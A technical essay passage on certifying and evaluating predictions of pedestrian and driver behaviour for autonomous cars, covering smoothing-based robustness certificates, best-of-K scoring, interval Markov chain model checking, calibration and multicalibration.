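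If p exceeds one half, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are still safe for every perturbation within R = σΦ⁻¹(p). It doesn't guarantee that the path the method outputs is safe, because a separate clustering step selects that path from all the sampled paths.

In practice, "all" means nearly all. The experiment used 1,000 noisy copies and drew 1,000 paths from each. A copy counted as safe if the lower confidence limit for its share of safe paths was at least 99%, which allowed at most one bad path in 1,000.

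The number of copies limits the radius, however good the predictor is. Suppose all 1,000 copies are safe. The true p may still be slightly below 1, so the calculation has to use a lower confidence limit. At p = 0.9924, a run of 1,000 safe copies would have a probability of 0.9924¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05%, so the limit is 0.9924. (The significance level in the experiment was 0.1%, and the reported figures fit an interval with half of that in each tail.) Then

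R = 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.9924) = 0.3 × 2.43 ≈ 0.73 metres

for the σ of 0.3 metres used on ETH/UCY. Ten thousand copies would raise the cap only to about 0.95 metres.

The definition lets each person's past path change by r, but the theorem limits the combined change for everyone, so a radius of 0.73 metres allows less change per person when others are present. With four neighbours and equal perturbations, each path can change by only 0.73/√5, or 0.33 metres. For a lone pedestrian, the radius is large enough to move the last two positions half a metre in opposite directions. Someone standing still would then seem to have jumped a metre in 0.4 seconds, and a change in the forecast would not be a genuine robustness failure.

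### What smoothing cost, and what it could not certify

The next table gives the best-of-20 ADE in metres on ETH/UCY, before smoothing and at four noise levels.

| Noise level | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | MID | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| σ = 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
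| σ = 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

MemoNet's error nearly tripled, while Trajectron++ and MID became slightly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the clustering step, which reduces the influence of stray forecasts. The scoring may also have helped. The unsmoothed predictor gets 20 random draws to come close to the recorded outcome, whereas the smoothed one gets 20 representatives chosen from 200,000 paths, which probably cover the possibilities more evenly. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, by contrast, MID's error rose from 5.87 to 8.56 pixels at the lowest noise level but was almost back to its original value at the highest.

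For the stricter version, in which all outputs count, the published results cover one path from ETH/UCY and one from the drone dataset. On the ETH/UCY path, with a limit of 2 metres, Trajectron++ and MID reached the cap of 0.73 metres, while AgentFormer and MemoNet received no certificate. With a limit of 3 metres, the radii for AgentFormer and MemoNet were 0.25 and 0.17 metres, and with 5 metres they were 0.70 and 0.56 metres.

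Limits of that size exclude very little. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about 6.2 metres in 4.8 seconds. A forecast that this person will stand still has an ADE of 3.4 metres, so it would pass a limit of 4 metres.

TrajPAC had returned "yes" for MemoNet's label robustness on the same path, with a limit of only 1 metre. That test used perturbations much smaller than the smoothing noise, and it required only the closest of 20 predicted paths to be near the recorded outcome.

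### One recorded outcome, two possible futures

Requiring every output to be near the recorded outcome does not work for the pedestrian at the kerb, who crosses 30% of the time. If crossing means setting off at once at 1.3 metres per second and waiting means standing still, the ADE between the two paths is 3.4 metres, so no path can be within 1 metre of both.

A predictor that outputs "crosses" in 30% of its runs and "waits" in the rest matches the reaction distribution exactly. Yet it always violates label robustness, even without a perturbation, because some of its possible outputs are far from the recorded outcome whatever the pedestrian does. A predictor that outputs "waits" every time satisfies label robustness in the 70% of cases where the pedestrian waits. Label robustness is therefore easier to satisfy by never predicting a crossing. Raising the limit s to 3.4 metres would let the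 first, better predictor pass, but "waits" would then pass even when the pedestrian crosses.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in TrajRS and name AgentFormer as an example of a predictor designed to produce diverse paths. AgentFormer is one of the two predictors they could not certify at 2 metres. The problem also affects predictors that are not random. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) notes that some predictors directly output a fixed set of K paths. If the set includes both a crossing and a wait, one of them must be wrong.

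Pure robustness allows both futures, because a disturbed output may be near any of the undisturbed ones. But it doesn't require every undisturbed output to have a disturbed one near it. If a small sensor error makes the predictor output only "waits", the predictor still satisfies pure robustness, because "waits" was among the undisturbed outputs. Yet it no longer predicts "crosses", the future that matters most for an approaching car. TrajPAC's test is stricter than the definition. It draws the undisturbed path at random and checks whether one of 20 disturbed paths is near it, so it would detect the missing crossings about 30% of the time.

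### The closest of 20

Best-of-20 scoring counts only the path closest to what the pedestrian actually did, so a predictor can include both crossing and not crossing among its 20 paths without penalty, and the proportions hardly matter. Suppose the true probability of crossing is 0.3. A predictor that outputs "crosses" with that probability will include both futures in its 20 paths 99.9% of the time. A predictor that outputs "crosses" with probability 0.7 is badly wrong, but it will include both just as often.

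A loose limit makes matters worse. TrajRS used 2 metres for the closest of 20 paths on ETH/UCY. For anyone who walks steadily at up to 2 metres per second, a predictor could meet that limit without using how the person has been moving. It would always output the same 20 paths from the last observed position, with one standing still and 19 leaving at 1.4 metres per second in evenly spaced directions, and at least one of them would have an ADE below 2 metres. Errors in the earlier positions would have no effect, because the predictor doesn't use them. It would do well on the specification but be useless to a car, which would have to brake for every pedestrian.

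Researchers know about this weakness. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that best-of-K error becomes deceptively low as the number of paths grows. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) lists several papers that question the method but still uses it so that its results remain comparable with those on standard datasets. *Recover to Predict* (2026) also reports best-of-K errors, along with a variant that adds a penalty based on the probability the predictor gave to its best path. This variant would at least distinguish a predictor that gives the actual future a high probability from one that gives it a low probability, but none of the certificates for pedestrian paths uses it.

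### Before the pedestrian moves

A car needs the guarantee while the pedestrian is still at the kerb, before any outcome has been recorded. Label robustness is undefined then, which is one reason *TrajPAC* also introduces pure robustness. The algorithm in *TrajRS* needs the recorded outcome to count the safe copies. Its best-of-20 version also uses the outcome to choose which of 20 representative paths to output, so it can't produce even a forecast until the pedestrian has moved.

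The percentile bounds of Bahari and colleagues can be computed from the observed positions alone. Computing a smoothed forecast with its bounds takes 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, which is fast enough for a moving car. The original predictor takes 0.07 seconds. In the first version of their paper, the bounds for multi-path forecasts also depended on the pedestrian's recorded path, because the algorithm kept only the output closest to it. The revised version computes bounds for each of the 20 predicted paths and uses the recorded path only to select which one counts toward the reported scores. A car would receive all 20 sets of bounds with no indication of which to rely on. The bounds limit how far an input error can shift each forecast, but the pedestrian may still walk outside all of them.

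Certificates for past cases can support a statistical claim about future ones. TrajRS reports a certified safety rate, the share of 500 recorded cases in which the forecast was within s of the outcome and the certified radius was at least a given size. If future pedestrians behave like those in the recordings, this rate estimates the share of future cases that would meet both conditions, to within about four percentage points. The car can't use the rate to determine whether its forecast for a particular pedestrian will meet them.

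## A driver model checked against probability limits

A specification can set an upper limit on the probability that a person does something dangerous, which robustness certificates don't do. An example is "the probability that this driver leaves the road while distracted is at most 10%". Proving such a statement requires a probabilistic model of the driver. Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, learned models of individual drivers from simulator data and used probabilistic model checking to check them against statements of this kind.

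### Markov chains with uncertain probabilities

A Markov chain has a finite set of states and, for each state, a probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. In an invented example, a distracted driver leaves the road with probability 0.1 on a straight stretch and, if still on the road, with probability 0.2 on the bend that follows. The probability of leaving the road on either section is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

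Estimates from data are never exact, so the researchers gave each state an uncertainty set of all the distributions over next states that they considered plausible. The sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in a set also belongs to it. If the first probability in the example can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of leaving the road is between 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 and 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.405. For larger chains, *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest values by convex optimisation.

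The researchers wrote the properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which combines probabilities with statements about the order of events. For example:

P≤0.1 [Distracted U Unsafe]

U stands for "until". The formula means that the probability that the car reaches an unsafe state, with the driver distracted at every step until then, is at most 10%. A drive on which the driver stays distracted but never leaves the road doesn't count towards the 10%, because "until" requires the car to eventually reach an unsafe state.

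With uncertainty sets, an upper limit holds only if the highest possible probability meets it, and a lower limit holds only if the lowest possible probability does. In the bend example, the probability ranges from 0.145 to 0.405, so "at most 0.45" holds. "At most 0.3" and "at least 0.3" both fail, so the failure of one limit does not prove that the opposite limit holds.

### From steering data to a chain

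The subjects drove four courses in CarSim, a commercial driving simulator, while a Microsoft Kinect sensor tracked their arms. A phone app distracted them with calls and texts. The researchers recorded over an hour of driving, sampling the steering angle every 30 milliseconds, and built a separate model for each driver.

A clustering algorithm first sorted the recorded moments into 50 groups according to the next four seconds of road, including its edges, curvature and obstacles. It then divided each group into three according to the positions of the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders over the past two seconds, which gave 150 clusters. The forecast for a cluster is the collection of steering movements the driver made in the 1.2 seconds after each moment in the cluster. A simplified model of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour converted these movements into trajectories, each about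 32 metres long.

The researchers sorted the trajectories in each cluster by whether they ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. They used the share ending in each region as a transition probability. They then linked clusters into a chain that follows a road with a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight section. The chain has 16 locations, of which seven are off the road and two mark the end of the manoeuvre. The other seven each have an attentive and a distracted version. In a second scenario, an obstacle blocks the lane just before the right turn.

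### Three drivers, four properties

The first property was the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The other three were the probabilities of completing the manoeuvre without swerving, without leaving the right lane and without braking. The researchers computed the highest and lowest values of these probabilities for three subjects, when attentive and when distracted, with and without the obstacle.

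All three subjects were less likely to reach an unsafe state when attentive, though the size of the difference varied. The obstacle made an unsafe state more likely for all of them. The second subject often ended up in the left lane, while the other two mostly stayed on the right. The first and second subjects braked often, and the third rarely did.

Not all of these properties measure danger. A driver who moves left to avoid the obstacle fails the right-lane property, although that may be the safest thing to do. The "without swerving" property depends on which clusters the driver passes through, because a whole cluster is labelled as swerving if enough of its trajectories swerve. A driver who never swerves could therefore still fail it.

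### Intervals that ignore the amount of data

The researchers tried two kinds of uncertainty set. The simpler one is an interval around the observed share p, with a "confidence level" CL:

[CL × p, (2 − CL) × p]

For p = 0.2 and CL = 0.95, the interval is [0.19, 0.21]. The formula doesn't include the number of observations, so the interval is the same whether 4 of 20 trajectories left the road or 800 of 4,000 did.

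The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives for x occurrences in n trials and an error probability δ as

[B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)]

where B(α; u, v) is the value that a variable with a Beta(u, v) distribution falls below with probability α. At 95% confidence, 4 of 20 gives an interval from 0.057 to 0.437, and 800 of 4,000 gives 0.188 to 0.213. To justify [0.19, 0.21] we would need about 6,150 independent observations. An hour of driving contains only 3,000 non-overlapping stretches of 1.2 seconds, an average of 20 for each of 150 clusters.

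The rule is least reliable for rare events, because the interval narrows as p falls. An outcome that never occurred in the data gets the interval [0, 0], which makes it impossible in the model. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 206 people saw illustrated scenes from a ride in an autonomous car and said what they would do. In the first highway scene, 18 people took over the driving, and in the second scene none of them went back to letting the car do most of it. The 2014 rule would give this transition a probability of zero, but between the second and third scenes, seven of the 76 people who were then driving did go back. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 of 18 extends to 0.185, so it allows for such returns.

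### A confidence level that runs backwards

The confidence level (CL) here represents how far the modeller trusts the measurements, so a higher CL produces a narrower interval, whereas in ordinary statistics it requires a wider one. For p = 0.2, a CL of 0.6 gives [0.12, 0.28], 0.99 gives [0.198, 0.202], and 1 gives exactly 0.2.

The second kind of uncertainty set, which the researchers used for their main results, has the same reversal. It's a likelihood region, containing every distribution that makes the observed data almost as probable as the best-fitting distribution does. Let β_max be the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting distribution and β the lowest log-likelihood allowed. In the standard construction, which *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reviews,

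confidence = F(2(β_max − β))

where F(z) is the probability that a chi-squared variable is at most z. The driver study instead uses

CL = 1 − F(2(β_max − β))

so the region shrinks as CL rises. For three possible next states, the study also uses three degrees of freedom in F. The standard number is two, because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

At CL = 0.95, the study's formula sets 2(β_max − β) to 0.35. A standard 95% region would use 5.99 and be about four times as wide in every direction. With a large sample, the study's region contains the true probabilities only about 16% of the time. This coverage falls to about 6% at a CL of 0.99 and is about 61% at a CL of 0.6, where the close match is a coincidence.

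These percentages assume that β is the log-likelihood of all the observations together. The paper defines β_max as Σ h log h, where h is a vector of transition frequencies, which is correct only if the frequencies sum to 1. Taken literally, the formula again omits the number of observations, so the region at CL = 0.95 would always be as large as a standard 95% region from 17 observations. For p = 0.2, it would run from 0.04 to 0.49. The published results better fit the assumption that β covers all the observations, because the likelihood regions gave less extreme probabilities than the intervals did.

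The reversal was a consistent convention rather than a misprint. Puggelli and colleagues use the same formula and describe CL = 1 as ordinary model checking without uncertainty. In the driver study, the probability of reaching an unsafe state fell as CL rose from 60% to 99%. Raising a normal confidence level would have added distributions to the set, so the highest probability would have risen. Distraction raised the risk at every setting, so that comparison doesn't depend on how CL is interpreted, but a claim that the risk stays below some limit "with 95% confidence" would.

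### The driver and the model of the driver

The model checker proves statements about the chain, so its guarantees are, as Puggelli and colleagues write of such methods, "only as good as the estimated model". Sadigh and colleagues did not compare the computed probabilities with how often the same subjects left the road on new drives. The proofs therefore don't establish that the limits hold for these three people even in the simulator, let alone on a real road.

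The choice of states leaves some things out of the model. The chain keeps a driver either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre, and the researchers left switching between the two to future work. The chain also has no separate state for fatigue or for the content of the text message.

The Markov assumption can turn such omissions into wrong probabilities. Suppose half of all text messages are absorbing, and a driver reading an absorbing message drifts out of the lane with probability 0.2 at each step, while a driver reading any other message never drifts. The average probability of drifting is therefore 0.1 per step. If an accident requires two drifts in a row, a chain that doesn't record the first drift gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The true risk is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Adding a state for "has just drifted" would correct the figure, but someone has to think of it, and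 each extra state leaves fewer observations for estimating the others.

Researchers can test the assumption. Tanevska and colleagues found that a model with two steps of memory fitted their data significantly better than an ordinary Markov chain in the highway scenario, but not in the suburban one. In both scenarios, the transition probabilities also changed from one pair of scenes to the next. Participants chose answers from a list rather than driving, so the results don't show how large these effects are when people drive.

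Another approach derives the chain from a theory of how drivers think. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) criticises the 2014 study for not modelling the driver's cognitive process. Its own chain uses ACT-R, a computational framework that represents human memory, perception and movement. In this chain, the probability of changing lane to overtake is e^(−αt), where t is the time gap to the car ahead and α is a parameter that could be estimated from real data. A reader can inspect and dispute this formula more easily than 150 clusters, but the proof still applies to real drivers only if the formula describes their behaviour accurately.

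### How much error the sets can absorb

The uncertainty sets in the 2014 method make some of the model's error explicit. They account for sampling error if they are the right size, and they can also cover some failures of the Markov assumption. In the algorithm of Puggelli and colleagues, an imaginary opponent picks a new distribution from the set at every step and may use the whole history to do so. The proof therefore covers any driver whose probabilities change over time or depend on the past, as long as those probabilities stay within the sets. A set running from 0 to 0.2 would cover the driver with the absorbing text messages.

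But statistical confidence sets don't stay that wide. With 10,000 observations, the 95% interval around the average of 0.1 is about 0.094 to 0.106. This interval excludes both 0 and 0.2, the only two probabilities the driver has, and puts the risk of two drifts in a row at 1.1% at most. That bound is wrong, and collecting more data would tighten it without correcting it.

*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003), the source of the likelihood sets, acknowledges the mismatch. It derives the sets on the assumption that the probabilities are fixed, then lets the probabilities vary within the sets because the fixed version is hard to solve. This is safe if the probabilities are fixed, since the calculation then considers more cases than necessary. It doesn't help if the person's behaviour varies by more than the sampling error.

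In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) treat the error of the human model as a separate quantity. They model the driver as maximising a learned reward function, and assume that the driver's true reward function differs from the learned one by less than δ. The autonomous car uses the learned model to plan, and an algorithm searches for actions by the real driver that would cause a crash. The search only needs to cover actions whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best. In two simulated scenarios, collisions became possible at δ = 0.11 and δ = 0.025. To estimate δ, they propose asking people which of two trajectories they prefer, but acknowledge that people's driving may not match their stated preferences.

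### Newer ways to verify learned chains

Current methods correct the interval rule. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard procedure for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains in which a controller also chooses actions. The procedure computes a Clopper–Pearson or similar interval for every transition and divides the permitted error probability among the intervals. If each of the seven on-road locations in the driver model had three possible next states, there would be 21 probabilities. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval would need a confidence of 99.76%, and the interval for a transition seen 4 times out of 20 would widen to about 0.02 to 0.56. With probability at least 95%, all the true probabilities then lie within their intervals, and the computed limits hold for the real system, provided that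 it is a Markov process with those states. If a state never occurs in the data, each of its transitions gets the interval [0, 1].

Researchers can often prove little with intervals this wide. Schnitzer and colleagues narrow them when several transitions depend on the same unknown quantities, since data about one transition then constrain the others. In their example, a known equation relates a Mars rover's chance of receiving a command to the reliability of two satellite channels. A similar equation for drivers might relate the risk of drifting on every bend to a single probability of looking at the phone, but researchers would have to establish it first.

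A model of an individual driver would probably keep learning. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid for a fixed number of observations, so recomputing them after every drive makes an error more likely. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs confidence sets that remain valid however often the data are checked.

Transitions that may or may not be possible are still hard to handle. An interval such as [0, 0.185] leaves open whether a person ever does something, and for complex properties that can change the verdict. Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods often assume the list of possible next states is known. For a driver, someone would have to list in advance everything the driver might do. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends verification to a broad class of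 properties even when intervals include zero, but the procedure is more complicated. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the established tool Storm can check interval models, so custom software is no longer required.

In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) verify Markov chains whose probabilities are predicted by a machine-learning model from a person's characteristics. Their method finds the best and worst case over every combination of characteristics in a group. They applied it to a 20-state model of patients after cardiac arrest, with a decision tree trained on data from 22,017 cases in Canada. The best-case net monetary benefit, which weighs health gains against costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women. A similar analysis could find the highest risk among all drivers under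 25. But the method treats the learned probabilities as exact, so its bounds don't account for sampling error. It also often ran out of time on neural networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

In *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026), a car plans around a human driver who chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as braking or driving through a crossing. The learned probabilities of these choices depend on the positions of both cars and come with a rigorous measure of uncertainty. The paper leaves uncertainty about how the driver carries out each manoeuvre to future work.

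Models of people are still a small part of this field. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists applications to insulin-pump users, pharmacy procedures and air traffic control, among others. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found that only 21 of 186 papers on computer-controlled physical systems dealt with uncertainty about human behaviour or preferences. Tanevska and colleagues planned to check their driver model with PRISM, the model checker used in the 2014 study, but had not done so when they published it. Some robot planners use bounds on past prediction errors instead of a model of the person.

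## Checking that predicted probabilities match what people do

Sadigh and colleagues calculated how likely each driver was to leave the road but did not compare the results with new drives. The comparison is easier for pedestrians, because each recorded path provides outcomes for many forecasts. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) uses this comparison to evaluate and train path predictors.

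### Ellipses around a predicted position

For each of a pedestrian's next 12 positions, these predictors output a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The distribution has a centre μ, which is the most probable position, and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the size, shape and direction of the ellipses around it. If the pedestrian's actual position X follows this distribution, the quantity

D = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ)

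is at most d with probability 1 − e^(−d/2). This is the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and D is the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. For example, if the ellipses are circles and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the pedestrian should be within 0.5 metres of the centre 39% of the time, within 1 metre 86% of the time and within 1.5 metres 99% of the time.

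Checking whether these percentages are right takes many recorded positions. The ellipses are prediction sets, and the researchers measured their marginal coverage, which is the share of all recorded positions that fell inside. A predictor is over-confident if this share is lower than the stated percentage and under-confident if it is higher. The researchers averaged the absolute difference between the two over 100 confidence levels to get a single calibration error.

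### Training for calibration

Most predictors of this kind learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one position equals ½ ln det Σ + ½ D plus a constant. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that minimising this loss pushes D towards zero, although D should vary widely. They also argue that improving the centres may be easier for a network than learning suitable ellipses.

A network can reduce D, the squared Mahalanobis distance, by enlarging its ellipses, but this also increases det Σ, which raises the loss. For circles with standard deviation σ and a mean squared prediction error of m, the average loss is 2 ln σ + m/(2σ²). It is lowest when σ² = m/2, which makes the average of D equal to 2, the mean of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Training ensures this match only on the training data. If the network has overfitted, its errors are larger for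 new pedestrians and its ellipses are too small. People's positions may also not follow a Gaussian distribution.

The new loss has two terms. The first penalises the average gap between the cumulative distribution of D across all pedestrians at a time step and the cumulative chi-squared distribution. The second penalises the distance between the predicted centre and the actual position. The networks stay the same.

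The researchers used four ETH/UCY datasets, with 70% of each for training and the rest for testing. They trained four network designs with the standard loss and, separately, with the new one. For one design, Social-LSTM, they also tested an earlier loss that adds a penalty on D. The table shows Social-LSTM's averages over the four datasets. The average displacement error (ADE) here is measured from the centre of each forecast, not from the best of 20 paths.

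| Training loss | ADE | Inside the 39% ellipse | Inside the 86% ellipse | Inside the 99% ellipse | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 m | 54% | 78% | 89% | 0.120 |
| Standard plus penalty on D | 1.27 m | 74% | 92% | 96% | 0.248 |
| New | 0.77 m | 48% | 83% | 94% | 0.070 |

The penalty on D made most of the ellipses too large. With the standard loss, too many positions were close to the centre and too many were far away, so the predictor's errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, which over-confidence alone would not explain. The new loss reduced both problems, but 6% of positions still fell outside the ellipse that should contain 99% of them. Such misses matter a great deal for a robot avoiding collisions, but they have little effect on an average over 100 confidence levels.

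The new loss lowered the calibration error in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset. The improvement was less reliable in unfamiliar places. When the researchers trained the newest network, DSTIGCN, on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, its average calibration error with the new loss was 0.152. On familiar scenes it was 0.056 with the new loss and 0.109 with the standard one.

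A single Gaussian also has only one peak, which doesn't suit the pedestrian at the kerb. After 4.8 seconds, someone who crosses is about 6.2 metres from the kerb and someone who waits hasn't moved. If 30% cross, a Gaussian with the correct average peaks 1.9 metres into the road, where nobody ends up. The researchers leave mixtures of several Gaussians to future work.

### Calibrated and uninformative

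On the ETH dataset, the new loss reduced DSTIGCN's calibration error from 0.157 to 0.060 but raised its average displacement error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. Poor forecasts can be well calibrated if the ellipses are large enough to match the errors.

This trade-off may help a robot avoid people. The researchers connected the predictors to a planner that steers a simulated robot through recorded crowds and limits the estimated probability of a collision. With the new version of DSTIGCN, the robot reached its goal in 40 of 44 runs on ETH, compared with 35 for the old version, but its average path grew from 15.8 to 20.6 metres and the journey took twice as long. The success rate rose in ten of the 16 combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one, and the changes were often only a few runs.

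For a yes-or-no event, a predictor f is calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v

where Y is 1 if the event happens. The event could be a crossing, or a user preferring one answer to another. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two sides of this equation, weighted by how often the predictor outputs each v.

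Suppose that half the people at our kerb stand back from the edge and cross with probability 0.1, while the other half stand at the edge and cross with probability 0.5. A predictor that outputs 0.3 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of all these people cross. A predictor that outputs 0.1 for the people standing back and 0.5 for those at the edge is also perfectly calibrated. Both meet the calibration requirement equally well, but an approaching car can use only the second to work out which people are more likely to cross.

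### Scoring rules that reward the true probability

The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 for a crossing and 0 for a wait, so lower is better. The expected scores are:

- Constant forecast: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- Informed forecast: ½(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) + ½(0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5²) = 0.17

To see why the true probability always gets the best expected score, suppose that someone crosses with probability p and the forecast is q. The expected score is

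p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a person takes an action with probability p and the predictor forecasts q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance in people's behaviour, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is zero only when q = p. By contrast, the expected absolute error is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 when p is below one half and at q = 1 when p is above it. Scoring by absolute error would therefore reward a predictor for always claiming certainty.

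Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the true distribution is the only forecast with the best expected score. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes how the expected value of such a score splits into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the kerb example, the uncertainty term is 0.21, which is the score of the best constant forecast. Both predictors have zero miscalibration, but the informed one also has a discrimination term of 0.04, which is the variance of its two probabilities, 0.1 and 0.5.

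*Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes that the logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The negative log-likelihood is the version of that score for positions, so Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced a strictly proper loss with one that isn't. Their calibration term depends only on the pooled values of D, so ellipses that are too large for some people can partly compensate for ellipses that are too small for others. Their evaluation doesn't include a proper score on the test data, so we can't tell whether the new forecasts as a whole came closer to people's behaviour.

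A proper score is good for comparing two predictors on the same people. With 100 independent pedestrians, the informed predictor would have the better average about 99% of the time. But the score has no natural pass mark. The best achievable score at this kerb is 0.17, but if we used that as the limit everywhere, a forecast of 0.3 for everyone would pass with a score of 0.11 on a street where everybody crosses with probability 0.05. We would already have to know the reaction distribution to set the right limit.

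### Calibration within groups

Another way to rule out the constant forecast is to check calibration within parts of the population. *On Individual Risk* gives an example in which it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance. The forecasts are calibrated over the whole year but are not calibrated on odd-numbered days alone, because it rains on all of them or on none.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a requirement called multicalibration. The specification's author chooses groups, which may overlap. For every group S and every forecast value v, the average true probability among members of S with forecast v must be within α of v. (The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.) If "people at the edge of the kerb" is a group, the constant forecast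 of 0.3 fails, because half of them cross.

Overlapping groups avoid some of the difficulty of dividing people into ever smaller categories. The ten yes-or-no features that produce 1,024 separate situations also produce 3,360 groups defined by four features each, such as "at the edge, after dark, alone and carrying a bag". If the features are independent and evenly split, each of these groups contains one person in 16, and the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

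Hébert-Johnson and colleagues construct a multicalibrated predictor by repeatedly correcting its forecasts. The algorithm finds a group of people who are all given a forecast of v but cross at an average rate of v + Δ, and changes their forecasts to v + Δ. Each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by Δ² times the share of people affected. This mean squared distance is at most 1 at the start, so if every correction has a Δ of at least 0.05 and affects at least 1% of people, the algorithm makes at most 40,000 corrections.

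In the kerb example, two corrections turn the constant forecast into the informed one. Each reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and together they account for the 0.04 difference between the Brier scores. Multicalibration therefore tends to improve accuracy rather than reduce it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any predictor there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the original's by less than 6α.

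Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the chosen groups. If the groups are "people over 60" and "people crossing after dark", and each contains as many people at the edge as standing back, the constant forecast is still multicalibrated.

### Tests that try to recognise a simulation

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, instead ask whether anyone could tell real outcomes from ones simulated using a predictor's probabilities. For example, wherever the predictor forecasts a 0.3 probability of crossing, the simulation draws "crosses" with probability 0.3.

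A test A receives a situation x and an outcome, and outputs 0 or 1. Let y be the real outcome and ỹ one simulated from the forecast. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a family of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the family satisfies

|P(A(x, y) = 1) − P(A(x, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε

The probabilities are averages over all situations. For example, suppose a test outputs 1 when someone stands at the edge and crosses. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for real outcomes, but 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for outcomes simulated from the constant forecast. The difference is 0.1, so the constant forecast fails if ε is below 0.1. A test that outputs 1 for every crossing doesn't detect the error, because it outputs 1 with probability 0.3 in both cases.

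Dwork and colleagues define four levels, depending on how much access the tests have to the predictor.

- No access: tests receive only the situation and the outcome. Passing them is closely related to having the correct average forecast in every group.
- Sample access: tests also receive the forecast for that person. This level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.
- Oracle access: tests can also ask the predictor for forecasts in other situations.
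- Code access: tests can examine the program itself.

A test can detect more errors if it receives the forecast. For example, a predictor might swap the two groups' probabilities, giving 0.5 to people standing back and 0.1 to people at the edge. Its average forecast is still 0.3, so a test that ignores where people stand and doesn't receive the forecast can't detect the error. A test that receives the forecast can output 1 when the forecast is 0.5 and the person crosses. It then outputs 1 with probability 0.05 for real outcomes and 0.25 for simulated ones.

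Giving the tests greater access to the predictor can greatly increase the computation needed to meet the requirement. At the first two levels, a predictor that passes never has to be much larger than the tests, however complicated people's behaviour is. With oracle access, there are cases where no efficient predictor can pass a set of efficient tests, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query the software, not only read its past predictions.

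### Does each pedestrian have a true probability?

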